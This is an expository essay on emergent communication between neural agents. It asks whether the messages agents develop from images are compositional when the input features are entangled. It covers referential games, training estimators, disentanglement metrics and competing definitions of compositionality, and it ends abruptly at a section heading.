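# Emergent languages from images: whether messages are compositional when features are not given as symbols

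## How artificial agents invent a language, and what they are given to talk about

Emergent communication is a branch of machine learning in which neural networks, called agents, develop a code because they need one to succeed at a shared task. The agents can pass each other discrete symbols, which mean nothing at the start and acquire meaning only through use. Linguists have run such simulations since about 1990 to study how human language could have begun. Deep-learning researchers took them up around 2016, partly to find out how a network might turn continuous input, such as an image, into combinations of discrete symbols. Bailey, Child and Weyde (2026) point out in *Deep Learning Agents and the Emergence of Compositional Languages* that large language models are poorly suited to answering this question, because they learn from human text that already has this structure. The agents in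 emergent-communication experiments start with no language. Most of the interesting recent results come from small models, with fewer than six million parameters.

In a compositional code, the meaning of a message follows from the meanings of its parts and the way they combine. Someone who knows the words "red" and "box" can understand "red box" without having heard the two together. A holistic code instead gives each object its own name, with no meaningful parts, so it works only for objects whose names have already been agreed.

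### One round of the game

Most experiments use some version of the signalling game that the philosopher David Lewis described in 1969. The most common version is the discrimination game, which many papers call a referential game. *Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input* (Lazaridou, Hermann and colleagues, 2018) sets up a round as follows.

Suppose the program draws a red box as the target, and a blue box, a red sphere and a green cylinder as distractors. One agent, the sender, sees only the red box and writes a message, a short sequence of symbols such as "7 3". The other agent, the receiver, gets the message and all four objects, without being told which is the target, and picks one. Both agents receive a reward of 1 if it picks the red box and 0 otherwise. Then a new round begins with a new target. A receiver that ignored the message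 would be right a quarter of the time, so accuracy well above 25% means that the message carries information.

According to Bailey and colleagues, experimenters have used anything from no distractors to thousands. With none, the receiver sees a single object and judges whether it is the one the sender meant. In some games the sender sees the distractors too. In all these games, the reward depends only on success. Nobody tells the agents which symbol should stand for what, and they get no extra reward for messages with meaningful parts.

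In the reconstruction game, the receiver has no candidates to choose from and must rebuild the target from the message. The pair of agents then resembles an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and tries to recover it, except that here the compressed form is a sequence of symbols. The two games require different amounts of information. A word for "red" is enough to pick out a red box from among three blue objects, but a receiver that must redraw the box also needs its shape and position. Brandizzi (2023), in *Towards More Human-like AI Communication*, notes that the receiver can output the target itself or only some of its symbolic attributes. That choice matters when the sender sees an image, because a receiver that has to fill in "colour: red, shape: box" works from a list of factors (the independent ways in which the scenes vary) written by the experimenter.

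### The agents and the problem of discrete symbols

Each agent has two main parts, an encoder and a recurrent network. The encoder turns the object into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The recurrent network, usually an LSTM, processes the symbols one at a time and keeps a running memory of the earlier ones. In the sender, this network starts from the object's vector and produces a probability for every symbol in the vocabulary. The program samples one symbol, feeds it back in, and repeats until the network emits a stop symbol or the message reaches its maximum length. In the receiver, the recurrent network reads the message and condenses it into a vector $z$. The receiver's own encoder turns each candidate $c$ into a vector $u_c$, and the receiver chooses a candidate with a probability that increases with the dot product $z \cdot u_c$, which measures how well the two vectors match.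 In the 2018 set-up the agents share no weights, so they can come to agree only through the messages and the reward.

Training such a system is difficult because the sender must choose symbols, while neural networks normally learn by gradients. The training procedure calculates how a tiny change in each weight would change the error, then adjusts every weight in the direction that reduces the error. But a tiny change in the sender's scores usually leaves the chosen symbol the same, and occasionally swaps it for an entirely different one. Neither outcome gives a usable slope, so the procedure cannot trace the receiver's error back through the message to adjust the sender's weights.

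One answer is REINFORCE, a reinforcement-learning rule from 1992. The program samples a message $m$ for target $t$, observes the reward $R$, and moves the sender's weights $\theta$ along

$$R \cdot \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(m \mid t).$$

Messages that led to a reward become more probable. Experimenters often subtract a running average from the reward, so that a message with a worse result than usual becomes less probable. The resulting estimate of how to adjust the agent is correct on average but very noisy, because each round tests only one of an enormous number of possible messages. In *Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games*, Havrylov and Titov (2017) gave their agents 10,000 symbols and allowed messages up to 14 symbols long, which makes about $10^{56}$ full-length messages possible.

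Their preferred alternative was the Gumbel-softmax estimator, which replaces the hard choice with a soft one. Where the sender gives symbol $k$ the probability $p_k$, the program adds a random number $g_k$ to $\log p_k$ and computes

$$\tilde{w}_k = \frac{\exp((\log p_k + g_k)/\tau)}{\sum_i \exp((\log p_i + g_i)/\tau)}.$$

The result is a blend of symbols, and as the temperature $\tau$ falls towards zero the blend approaches a single symbol. Gradients can pass through a blend, but a blend can also carry far more information than a symbol. When Havrylov and Titov trained on blends and tested on real symbols, success dropped by up to 20%. They therefore used the "straight-through" version, in which the receiver always gets one discrete symbol but the gradient is calculated as if it had received the blend. This makes the gradient slightly wrong, but after the first 400 updates it still pointed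 broadly the right way (within 90 degrees of the true gradient) more than 99% of the time. REINFORCE usually needed about five times as many updates, though it did better when messages were one symbol long.

Both methods remain standard. Of the 34 main studies that Bailey and colleagues tabulate, 16 use straight-through Gumbel-softmax and 11 use REINFORCE, and most of the others combine or compare methods.

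### A red box in three forms

Researchers have given the sender's encoder three kinds of input, and each represents the same red box very differently.

The simplest is an attribute vector, which has separate entries for the value of each factor. The scenes that Lazaridou and colleagues generated in 2018 contain objects in eight colours, with blue first on the list and red second, and in five shapes, with the box first and then rounder forms such as spheres and cylinders. Written as attributes, a red box would be

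`0 1 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 1 0 0 0 0`

with a 1 in the second colour slot and a 1 in the first shape slot. A red sphere has exactly the same first block. The input is disentangled: each factor has its own part, and the experimenter has already decided that colour and shape are the things worth separating. An agent that has never met a red box has still met both of its active entries, one in red spheres and the other in blue boxes. Attribute vectors can be much longer than this. For the symbolic half of their study Lazaridou and colleagues described 463 everyday concepts, such as cats and sofas, by 573 yes-or-no properties, of which an average concept has about 11.

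The second form is raw pixels. In the same study, the image of a red box is a grid of 124 by 124 points with three colour intensities each, or 46,128 numbers between 0 and 255. No single number stands for "red" or for "box". The colour is spread over whichever pixels the box covers, and the shape depends on how those pixels are arranged. Moving the box changes the numbers that encode both, even though its colour and shape stay the same. Such an input is entangled, meaning that no single part of it corresponds to a single factor. The encoder was an eight-layer convolutional network, the standard type for images. Its weights started random, and it was trained only on the reward from the game.

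The third form lies between the other two. The experimenter passes the picture through a vision network already trained to classify photographs, and gives the agents that network's internal activations. *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language* (Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni, 2016) used a network called VGG and tested two versions of this input. Each picture became either 4,096 numbers from the layer just before the output, or the network's output probabilities for 1,000 named object categories. In the second version, a photograph of a red box would become a list of probabilities for what kind of thing it shows, which is close to an attribute vector with soft values. The 4,096 numbers have no such labels, but they come from a network trained on human categories. Results from pretrained features are therefore weak evidence about what agents can extract from images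 by themselves. Lazaridou and colleagues made the same objection in 2018, noting that such features already encode which objects are present and what properties they have.

### From hand-built meanings to photographs

For most of the field's history, the agents had no images. In a much-cited 1998 simulation, the cognitive scientist John Batali gave a population of 30 recurrent networks 100 meanings to express, each combining one of ten pronoun-like referents ("you", "me") with one of ten predicates ("happy", "sad"). Wagner, Reggia and colleagues described the procedure in *Progress in the Simulation of Emergent Communication and Language* (2003). Each meaning was a string of ten bits, four for the referent and six for the predicate, and the agents expressed it in strings of up to 20 letters from a four-letter alphabet. Agents were not rewarded for successful communication. They learned by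 training on other agents' strings paired with the intended meanings. To produce a string, an agent tested each letter on its own network and kept the one that brought its interpretation closest to the intended meaning. Later work revived this procedure as the obverter method. After at least 15,000 rounds, the average string had shrunk from 20 letters to about four, and many strings had recognisable parts. "You are happy" was "cdab" and "you are sad" was "bab", with "ab" for "you".

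The regularity is real, but its obvious source is the structure of the meanings the agents were given. Hurford, in *Expression/Induction models of language evolution*, compared five simulations of this generation, including Batali's, and found that all took a fixed set of structured meanings as given. In several, the classes of words that emerged matched the classes of terms in the meanings one to one. On Hurford's account, Batali's networks produced strings that mapped naturally onto a division between predicate and referent already present in the bits. Popescu-Belis and Batali, in *Incremental simulations of the emergence of grammar*, conceded in 2000 that it was often unclear how much implicit knowledge such agents got from "the way meaning itself is encoded".

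A few early researchers tried something closer to perception. In 1995 Hutchins and Hazlehurst had networks agree on signals for 12 "visual scenes", which were phases of the moon on a six-by-six grid. But as Wagner and colleagues remark, nothing in the network treated the 36 inputs as a picture, and each signal was a single unstructured pattern. Steels (1998) went further, using two robotic heads that tracked moving objects with black-and-white cameras and played language games about what had just happened in front of them.

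The first deep-learning results with photographs came in 2016, when Lazaridou and colleagues had two agents play a two-picture discrimination game. The agents received photographs of the 463 concepts as VGG features and succeeded 99 to 100% of the time in every configuration. One type of sender achieved this with only two symbols, which roughly divided living from non-living things. Each message was a single symbol, which has no parts, so the experiment could show that symbols line up with categories but could not test for compositionality.

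Havrylov and Titov removed that limit a year later by using sequences of symbols. Their receiver picked the target photograph from among 127 distractors about 96% of the time, compared with less than 1% for guessing. In the messages they inspected, symbol 5747 in first position went with pictures of animals, and a longer sequence beginning with it went with a particular type of bear. The same symbol in third position matched no category they could name. They interpreted this as a hierarchical code that goes from general to specific, and noted that natural languages build meaning on other principles. However, they inspected only a small sample by hand. The agents also used VGG features, so they may have inherited the category "animal" from the vision network.

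The result that did most to sober the field came from agents with attribute vectors. Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, built a world of 64 objects from four colours, four styles and four shapes. One agent saw the object, the other had to find out two of its attributes, and they exchanged single symbols over two rounds of questions and answers. Kottur and colleagues held back a fifth of the objects for testing. In every condition the agents scored 100% on the training objects, but their performance on the unseen ones differed widely:

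| Symbols for the questioner | Symbols for the answerer | Answerer remembers the first round | Both attributes right on unseen objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | yes | 25.6% |
| 3 | 12 | yes | 38.5% |
| 3 | 4 | no | 74.4% |

When each agent had 64 symbols, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and gave every object its own code, a holistic solution that could not describe new objects. With 12 answer symbols, exactly one for each attribute value, the agents still did not match symbols to values, and a symbol's meaning changed with the question and the round. Each symbol took on one consistent meaning for each question only in the last condition. That condition changed both the vocabulary and the memory, so the experiment does not show which mattered more, and the test set had only about 13 objects. However, Bailey and colleagues reviewed about ten years of work and concluded that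 a vocabulary smaller than the number of meanings is clearly necessary for compositional codes to emerge.

So even agents that received colour, style and shape in separate slots did not name them separately until the experimenters left them little choice. Attribute vectors have nonetheless remained the more common input. In the table that Bailey and colleagues compiled, 18 of the 34 studies used only symbolic inputs, 11 used only inputs such as images, and five tried both. Lazaridou and colleagues compared attributes and pixels in 2018. Agents given pixels face a task that Kottur's never had, because they must learn to separate colour from shape in those 46,128 numbers before they can name either. They are rewarded whenever the receiver picks the right picture, whether or not they have learned that separation. The experimenter who generated the scenes can compare the messages with the list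 of factors, but the agents have never seen that list. Would a code that matches it emerge from images, and if not, what are the messages about?

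## What it means for features to be entangled in an image

Factors are the independent ways in which scenes vary. *Compositional Generalization in Unsupervised Compositional Representation Learning* (Xu, Niethammer and Raffel, 2022) treats a set of scenes as the Cartesian product of its factors, which contains every combination of their values. One of the paper's datasets, MPI3D-Real, consists of photographs of a robot arm holding an object. It has six object colours, six shapes, two sizes, three camera heights, three background colours and 40 settings for each of the arm's two axes, which makes 1,036,800 images.

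The rendering function $g$ turns a scene's factor values, $z = (z_1, \dots, z_K)$, into an image, $x = g(z)$. For generated scenes, $g$ is a graphics program. The sender gets only $x$, which its encoder turns into a representation. The terms "disentangled" and "entangled" apply to this representation as well as to the input. The representation is disentangled if each factor has its own part that changes only with that factor, and entangled otherwise.

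### Eight pixels

One example is an image with two rows and four columns of pixels, all black (0) except for a lit two-by-two square. The image has two factors, the square's position (left, middle or right) and its brightness (9 or 5).

```
bright, left    bright, middle    bright, right    dim, left
  9 9 0 0          0 9 9 0           0 0 9 9        5 5 0 0
  9 9 0 0          0 9 9 0           0 0 9 9        5 5 0 0
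```

Moving the bright square from left to middle changes four pixels, and moving it from left to right changes all eight. Dimming it changes four pixels, and which four depends on where the square is. No single pixel represents position, because a 0 in the top left corner could mean the square is in the middle or on the right, and a 9 there reflects both position and brightness. The attribute vector for the first image, `1 0 0 | 1 0`, represents position and brightness separately.

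Whether features count as entangled depends on which factors somebody has chosen, such as position and brightness. *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (Higgins, Amos and colleagues, 2018) builds this choice into its definition. It divides the changes a scene can undergo into independent kinds, and calls a representation disentangled with respect to that division if each kind of change affects only its own part of the representation. Its example is an object on a grid that can move sideways, move up and down, or step around a circle of hues, and that reappears on the opposite side when it crosses an edge. Column, row and hue are the obvious factors. But if the grid has as many columns as there are hues, one could replace the hue number with the hue number minus the column number, counting around the circle. Together with the column, this new number identifies the hue just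 as well, and every combination of the two values occurs. A sender that used this pair would have an orderly two-part code, but an experimenter checking for hue would see a jumble.

Higgins and colleagues accept that such mixed divisions are possible but call them unnatural, and suggest that an agent could discover the natural ones by acting on the world. Some familiar factors, such as the three angles of an object's rotation, do not meet their definition. Turning an object by 90° about one axis and then another gives a different result from making the same turns in reverse order, so no representation can encode the three angles in independent parts.

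### Present, readable, separate, salient

When researchers say that a network "represents" colour, they may mean any of four things. The information may be present, so that some procedure, however complicated, can recover the colour. It may be linearly readable, so that a linear probe can recover it using only weighted sums of the numbers in the representation. It may be separate, stored in numbers that encode no other feature. Or it may be salient, meaning strong enough or easy enough to extract that the agent learns to use it during training.

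Presence is a very weak condition. Xu and colleagues point out that a powerful classifier with enough labelled examples would score well even on an encoder that passed the pixels through unchanged. In *DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022), neural-network probes given the raw pixels of MPI3D-Real scored 0.99 out of 1 for the information they recovered about the seven factors.

In the eight-pixel images, both factors are linearly readable despite being entangled. The pixels sum to 36 for a bright square and 20 for a dim one. The first column is lit only when the square is on the left, the last only when it is on the right, and neither when it is in the middle. A small change to the images removes this property. Make the background grey (5) and the square either white (9) or black (1), and show one row of each image:

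```
white, left    black, left    white, right    black, right
  9 9 5 5        1 1 5 5        5 5 9 9         5 5 1 1
```

The two left-hand squares average to plain grey, and so do the two right-hand ones. A linear probe's score for the average of two images is the average of its scores for each. A probe that classified all four squares correctly would therefore have to classify plain grey as both "left" and "right", which is impossible. So no linear probe can tell the two positions apart, but a network with one hidden layer can, by checking whether the first column differs from grey. The image contains the position, but the position is neither linearly readable nor separate. *What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020) uses the same logical pattern, exclusive-or, as its standard example of a difficult feature.

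Factors can also be linearly readable without being separate. Eastwood and colleagues took the true factor values and mixed them, so that every number in the new list was a nearly equal blend of all seven. A linear probe still recovered everything. To measure separation, they compute for each number $i$ the share $P_{ij}$ of its usefulness that goes to predicting factor $j$, and score

$$D_i = 1 + \sum_{j=1}^{K} P_{ij} \log_K P_{ij}.$$

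A number that helps predict only one factor scores 1, and a number that helps predict all of them equally scores 0. With two factors, a 90:10 split scores 0.53. Their mixture scored 0.13 overall, compared with 0 for a perfectly even one. But the same mixture would count as disentangled under the definition of Higgins and colleagues, which allows a "part" to be a direction in the space of representations as well as a single number. Conversely, Xu and colleagues note that a linear probe can fail to recover a perfectly separated factor. For example, if a number depended only on position but stored the columns in scrambled order, the probe would fail to predict the column number.

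Separation scores can depend on the probe and the metric used. Raw MPI3D pixels scored 0.22 when Eastwood and colleagues used a neural network as the probe and 0.84 when they used a random forest, which is a collection of decision trees. This is probably because a tree can pick out single pixels, such as a corner pixel that shows only the background. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) also reports that a representation can count as disentangled under one metric but not another.

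For an agent, readability probably matters more than separation, since the next layer of its network starts by taking weighted sums, which can undo a linear mixture. Eastwood and colleagues compared 30 learned representations on 14 artificial tasks. Their readability score correlated at 0.96 with the performance of linear classifiers, and their separation score correlated much more weakly. However, the tasks were simple functions of the same seven factors, which favours a measure of how easily those factors can be read.

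Salience depends on the task and the training as well as on the representation. Hermann and Lampinen trained image classifiers on pictures in which colour and shape predicted the label equally well. After training, a linear probe could read colour almost perfectly and shape much less well, and in some layers shape had become less readable than before training. When the two features were shape and texture, shape was more readable. The same ranking (colour, shape, texture) already held in networks with random weights, so the networks came to rely on the feature that was easiest to read at the start. In a test without images, an easy feature sometimes suppressed a difficult one that predicted the label more reliably. A probe's accuracy on a feature is also an imperfect guide to how much the network uses that feature. In the experiments of *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity,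 learning order, position, and more* (2024), networks represented features in substantially different ways even when the features had equivalent roles in the output, depending for instance on which was learned first.

These distinctions affect how to read the best-known probing result in emergent communication, which comes from a pixel game by Lazaridou and colleagues. The sender and receiver saw the target in different places, and colours and shapes were equally common. The agents settled on five messages, one for each colour. Linear probes on the sender's encoder recovered the object's position 89.4% of the time, its colour 82.0% and its shape 47.1%, where guessing would give 20% for position and shape. Position was easy to read but could not help the receiver, which saw the object somewhere else. Shape would have helped, but the encoder represented it weakly and the messages did not convey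 it. Lazaridou and colleagues concluded that disentanglement seems to be necessary for communication from pixels. But a linear probe measures how easily a factor can be read and cannot show whether it is separate from other factors. The result supports the narrower conclusion that the agents did not name a factor that was hard to read. Since the game trained the encoder, shape may also have been hard to read because the messages never described it.

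### Why images alone do not determine the factors

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that an encoder cannot discover the factors from images alone, however many it processes, without assumptions about both the model and the data. If $z$ is a vector of at least two continuous, statistically independent factors, there are infinitely many invertible functions $f$ for which $f(z)$ has exactly the same distribution as $z$, although every entry of $f(z)$ depends on every factor.

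Two factors are enough to see why. Let $z_1$ be brightness and $z_2$ horizontal position, both following the standard normal (bell-shaped) distribution. Plotted as points, the scenes form a round cloud, whose density depends only on the distance from the centre. Now rotate the axes by 45°:

$$\hat z_1 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad \hat z_2 = \frac{z_2 - z_1}{\sqrt 2}.$$

A round cloud looks the same after any rotation, so $\hat z_1$ and $\hat z_2$ are again independent and normally distributed. But changing only the brightness now changes both. A second rendering function that rotates $\hat z$ back before drawing the picture would produce the same images with the same frequencies. Someone who has only the images cannot tell which pair of factors generated them, and a representation that separates one pair must mix the other.

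The proof extends this to factors with other distributions by stretching each factor separately until it is normally distributed, rotating, and then undoing the stretching. In symbols, $f(z) = T^{-1}(A\,T(z))$, where $T$ is the stretching and $A$ the rotation. Since $T$ never combines factors, all the mixing comes from $A$, and almost any angle of rotation mixes them. The theorem does not cover discrete factors, such as the colours and shapes in most games, but the column-and-hue example shows the same problem for them. If all combinations are equally common, the frequencies of the images give no reason to prefer one description over the other.

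The theorem does not show that networks always fail to find the factors. Locatello and colleagues say that real data may have structure that a suitable model could exploit, although in their tests of six methods the random starting weights and the settings mattered more than the choice of method. Later work has identified sufficient assumptions. *On the Identifiability of Quantized Factors* (2023) shows that factors can be recovered even if they are not independent, though only as ranges of values, provided that their joint distribution has abrupt jumps of a certain kind. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) assumes that small changes in different factors move the image in perpendicular directions, where each pixel counts as one dimension. A smooth spot of light meets this condition for brightness and position, because brightening raises all its pixels in proportion,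 while a slight shift raises the pixels on one side and lowers those on the other by the same amount. If the factors are also independent and at most one is normally distributed, the images determine them. Rotated factors can then be distinguished from the originals. For example, two evenly distributed factors fill a square, which becomes a diamond when rotated by 45°.

The 2026 paper's result is compatible with the impossibility theorem, although the paper presents it as a direct challenge. The perpendicularity condition is the kind of assumption about the data that Locatello and colleagues said was necessary. The colour and shape of a rendered box are not guaranteed to satisfy it.

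Agents in a game also have a training signal, which the theorem doesn't cover. If the receiver sees the target in a different place, for instance, messages about position bring no reward. But two agents that both used $\hat z_1$ and $\hat z_2$ could pick the right object as often as two that used brightness and position. So the game determines how far the signal favours the experimenter's factors.

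### Where pretrained features fall

Features from a pretrained vision network are much shorter than the list of pixels, but they still mix attributes together. Eastwood and colleagues tested ResNet18, a network trained to classify photographs, which reduces each image to 512 numbers. With neural-network probes, these numbers scored 0.99 for information about the MPI3D factors but 0.16 for separating them, slightly below the raw pixels' separation score.

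Newer networks come closer to a weaker form of separation, in which each factor has its own direction. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) examined CLIP and SigLIP, which learn from captioned images, and DINO, which learns from images alone. They measured how closely the representation of a red box, for example, matches the sum of one vector for "red" and another for "box". Such sums explained roughly 40 to 60% of the variation, compared with 12 to 42% for a random baseline. The directions for different factors were also nearly perpendicular, with an average similarity of about 0.1, compared with 0.32 in an untrained network. The more closely a network fitted this pattern, the better linear probes did on unseen combinations of factors. Such features give an agent much, but not all, of the separation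 between factors.

Pretraining also affects what is salient. Mihai and Hare (2021), in *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games*, repeated the 127-distractor game of Havrylov and Titov with small photographs from ten classes, and compared three versions of the same vision network:

| Vision network | Receiver picks the target | Average rank of images from the target's class |
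|---|---|---|
| Pretrained on labelled photographs, then frozen | 90% | 46 |
| Random weights, frozen | 93% | 52 |
| Trained only by the game | 94% | 57 |

The rank shows how highly the receiver rated other pictures of the target's class, such as other cars when the target was a car. Messages that fully captured the class would give an average rank of about 7, and messages that identified the picture without regard to its class would give about 60. Pretrained features shifted the messages only part of the way towards object class, which the network had been trained to recognise, and the agents succeeded slightly more often without them. Akkerman, Le and Alhama likewise found no benefit from pretrained networks in *The Emergence of Compositional Languages in Multi-entity Referential Games* (2024), and used a small network trained through the game. Their scenes were pairs of black silhouettes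 on a grid.

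## What "compositional" means when the sender is given no parts

Compositionality usually means that the parts of an expression and the way they are combined determine its meaning. This definition comes from the study of human language and is often named after the logician Gottlob Frege. *Compositional Obverter Communication Learning from Raw Visual Input* (Choi, Lazaridou and de Freitas, 2018) applied it to agents that describe images, and many other papers on emergent languages quote it. The definition is easy to apply to "red box" because English speakers already know both words. With a message such as "7 3", nobody knows in advance whether the symbols are words or what the whole message is about.

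The principle also rules out very little. *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality* (Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2024) points out that it puts no limit on the rule that leads from parts to meanings. Even a list that pairs "kicked the bucket" with its idiomatic meaning counts as a rule. The principle also treats compositionality as all or nothing, although words in human languages often change meaning depending on the words around them.

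The formal version, which goes back to Richard Montague's work of 1970, is an equation. Andreas (2019), in *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning*, adapts it to learned codes. Let $f$ be the sender, which turns an object $x$ into a message, and let $D$ be a function that divides objects into parts, so that $D(\text{red box}) = \langle \text{red}, \text{box} \rangle$. The code is compositional if there is an operation $*$ such that

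$$f(x) = f(x_a) * f(x_b) \quad \text{whenever} \quad D(x) = \langle D(x_a), D(x_b) \rangle.$$

In a structure-preserving map like this, called a homomorphism, naming the whole object gives the same result as naming its parts and combining the names. Linguists usually define the map from sentences to meanings, but here it goes from objects to messages.

Checking this equation requires $D$. An attribute vector supplies $D$, but when the input is an image, the division into colour and shape exists only in the program that drew the picture or in the mind of the person looking at it.

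### Four objects and three codes

Suppose that the world contains only a red box, a red sphere, a blue box and a blue sphere. Besides colour and shape, one can define a factor called "match": the red box and the blue sphere match, and the other two objects do not. (This is the exclusive-or pattern again.) Here are three codes a sender might use:

| Object | Colour–shape code | Arbitrary code | Colour–match code |
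|---|---|---|---|
| red box | a a | f g | a a |
| red sphere | a b | h k | a b |
| blue box | b a | m n | b b |
| blue sphere | b b | p q | b a |

The colour–shape code has one symbol for colour and one for shape. The arbitrary code never reuses a symbol, so knowing three of its names does not help with the fourth. In the colour–match code, the second symbol is "a" for a match and "b" for a mismatch. All three codes give each object its own message, so a receiver that has learned any of them always picks the right object, and the reward is the same.

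The colour–match code is perfectly compositional with respect to colour and match, since it has one symbol for each, but not with respect to colour and shape. Painting the red box blue changes both symbols, and the second symbol "a" means "box" after one colour and "sphere" after the other. Kuciński, Kołodziej and colleagues (2021), in *Catalytic Role Of Noise And Necessity Of Inductive Biases*, use nearly the same example, with squares and circles, and conclude that a code is compositional only with respect to a stated set of features.

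"Match" has the same logical status as colour and shape, although it sounds contrived, because any two of the three factors determine the third. For example, an object is a box if it is red and matching or blue and mismatching. The three factors give the only three ways to split the four objects into two pairs, so every unambiguous code with two symbols and two positions is perfectly compositional over some pair of these factors. Of the 24 such codes, eight name colour and shape.

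The same trick works in larger worlds. With four colours, four shapes, and two-symbol messages with four options for each symbol, about 21 trillion codes give every object its own message. Only 1,152 of them use one symbol for colour and the other for shape. But if researchers may choose the factors after seeing the messages, they can define one as whatever the first symbol distinguishes and the other as whatever the second distinguishes. Every one of the 21 trillion codes then counts as compositional, so calling a code compositional is uninformative.

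### Fitting the parts

Andreas's proposal deals with a different difficulty. Even if the experimenter knows that the objects divide into colour and shape, nobody knows which piece of a message means "red", and a real code may follow its own rules only approximately. The proposal therefore treats the words as unknowns and fits them.

The experimenter supplies the division $D$, a way of combining parts $*$ (such as addition), and a measure of distance $\delta$ between messages. Each basic part, such as "red" or "box", gets an adjustable vector. Combining these vectors according to $D$ gives a predicted message $\hat f(x)$ for each object. An optimiser then adjusts the vectors to minimise the total distance $\sum_x \delta(f(x), \hat f(x))$. The average distance that remains is the tree reconstruction error, which is zero exactly when the homomorphism equation holds.

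For the colour–shape code, the fit would assign "red" an "a" in first position and "box" an "a" in second position, and it would reproduce every message. For the colour–match code, the best fit gets six of the eight symbols right if each colour and each shape must contribute one fixed symbol, and all eight if the experimenter supplies colour and match instead.

The way of combining parts also needs a restriction. Andreas proves that, when every object has its own division, some operation always achieves zero error, namely a table listing the right message for every pair of parts. With such a table, even "f g" counts as composed of "red" and "box". So the experimenter must choose both the parts and a limited way of combining them in advance, and the procedure finds only the words. Korbak, Zubek and Rączaszek-Leonardi (2020), in *Measuring non-trivial compositionality in emergent communication*,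 note that the fitting procedure has direct access to the underlying division, unlike the agents in a signalling game. Andreas leaves open the case in which no division is available, where one would have to discover the parts and the words together, as in learning a grammar from unannotated text.

### Three places to find the parts

Most researchers who work with images take the parts from the experimenter's own factors. To apply Andreas's measure to images, *Multimodal Generative Models for Compositional Representation Learning* (2019) explicitly assumes an "oracle" that converts each image into a tree of objects and relations, such as a red square above a blue circle. For generated scenes, the settings of the drawing program can replace the oracle. Bailey and colleagues list 26 studies that compare distances among messages with distances among meanings. Eleven of these used images generated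 from discrete settings, which can serve directly as the meanings.

These factors are fixed before training, so results from different experiments are comparable. They also let researchers test whether agents arrive at categories like ours. However, a negative result is hard to interpret. Agents using the colour–match code would look partly disorganised, although their code is completely regular. Results on photographs are even harder to interpret because photographs come with no list of settings, and Bailey and colleagues note that there may be no single objective set of concepts for them.

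A second option is to judge the messages against the sender's own internal representation. *Information Structure in Mappings* (Conklin, 2025) treats both languages and neural networks as mappings from one space to another. A sender that looks at images uses two mappings, one from the image to a vector and one from the vector to a message, and we can test whether the second preserves structure regardless of what the first did. If the vector encodes colour and match and the messages name each separately, the language is compositional and the oddity comes from the sender's vision. This approach needs no labels, so it works for photographs. According to Bailey and colleagues, Garcia and colleagues (2022) used the agents' own representations as the meanings.

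But the vector does not come divided into parts either. Distances between vectors show which images the sender treats as similar, but not which factors make them similar. Messages can also fit the vector too easily, because the game trains the vision and the messages together. A layer just before the choice of symbols may be little more than the message in another format. The receiver also has its own representation, which may divide the world differently.

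The remaining option is to accept whatever division makes the code simplest. Elmoznino and colleagues base their definition on Kolmogorov complexity: $K(Z)$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs $Z$, which here is a whole set of representations. They assume that for compositional representations this program has two main components, a list of "sentences" $W$ made of discrete symbols and a rule that turns sentences into vectors, plus corrections for any errors. The degree of compositionality is

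$$C(Z) = \frac{K(Z)}{K(Z \mid W)}.$$

The numerator is large when there is a lot to express. The denominator counts the rule and the corrections, which must still be specified once the sentences are known. $W$ is whatever appears in the shortest program, so the experimenter does not choose it. Arbitrary names score badly because their rule is a table with one entry per object. For ten colours and ten shapes, that table has 100 entries, while a rule with one entry per word has 20.

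This definition excludes Andreas's all-purpose table without banning any particular operation, and it makes compositionality a matter of degree. No algorithm can compute $K$, and Elmoznino and colleagues did not try to estimate $C(Z)$ for real networks. For emergent languages, they used a variant in which the agents' messages serve as $W$, and they took $Z$ to be a list of objects with symbolic attributes, so the meanings were again the experimenter's factors.

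Simplicity also does little to distinguish colour–shape from colour–match. A program needs only one extra instruction to turn "match" back into "shape", however many objects there are. Kolmogorov complexity is defined only up to a constant that depends on the programming language, so a difference this small is not meaningful. Elmoznino, Kasetty and colleagues (2026), in *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure*, criticise earlier definitions for relying on parts supplied from outside. Their measure captures regularities that appear only when the pieces of a single object, such as a string or an image, are modelled together. It still depends on how the object is divided into pieces, and because it does not compare messages with meanings, it cannot show whether a symbol stands for shape or match.

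### What could make one division the right one

As with column and hue, the data alone cannot determine which features are the parts when all combinations are equally common. Kuciński and colleagues state this as a theorem, a discrete counterpart of the impossibility result for continuous factors, and infer that compositional codes need some prior assumption in both the data and the training. Conklin makes the general point that the same data can fit more than one generalisation, and cites the philosopher Nelson Goodman. In Goodman's example, "grue" describes things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue.

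Acting on the objects does give a reason to describe them by colour and shape rather than by colour and match. Painting a box changes only its colour, and remoulding it changes only its shape. If the box is described by colour and match, painting changes both. Higgins and colleagues had this sort of evidence in mind, but the agents in most of these games only look at pictures.

The vision network may favour some factors too, since an exclusive-or feature such as match is harder to extract than colour or shape. Kuciński and colleagues tested the influence of vision by cutting images of coloured shapes into tiles and shuffling the tiles. With tiles eight pixels wide, accuracy fell from 97% to 53%. The messages also became less compositional over colour and shape, though the drop was much smaller in runs that still communicated well. The researchers concluded that the convolutional network's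 visual bias matters but is not the only influence.

The task can determine what a code is compositional over. In the standard version of Kuciński and colleagues' game, the receiver reports the target's colour and shape through two separate outputs. In another version, they randomly reassigned the 16 colour–shape combinations to pairs of made-up labels, each of which depended on both colour and shape. The sender saw the same kind of pictures, but the resulting codes were compositional over the made-up labels and not over colour and shape. Training on separate labels provides a much stronger signal than the reward in a discrimination game, so this result doesn't show that every task has the same effect.

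I would therefore be wary of calling any division correct without naming a purpose.

A receiver that must fetch any blue object, whatever its shape, needs a word for colour, and one that must sort matching objects from mismatching ones needs a word for matching.

### Whether an attribute vector is already a language

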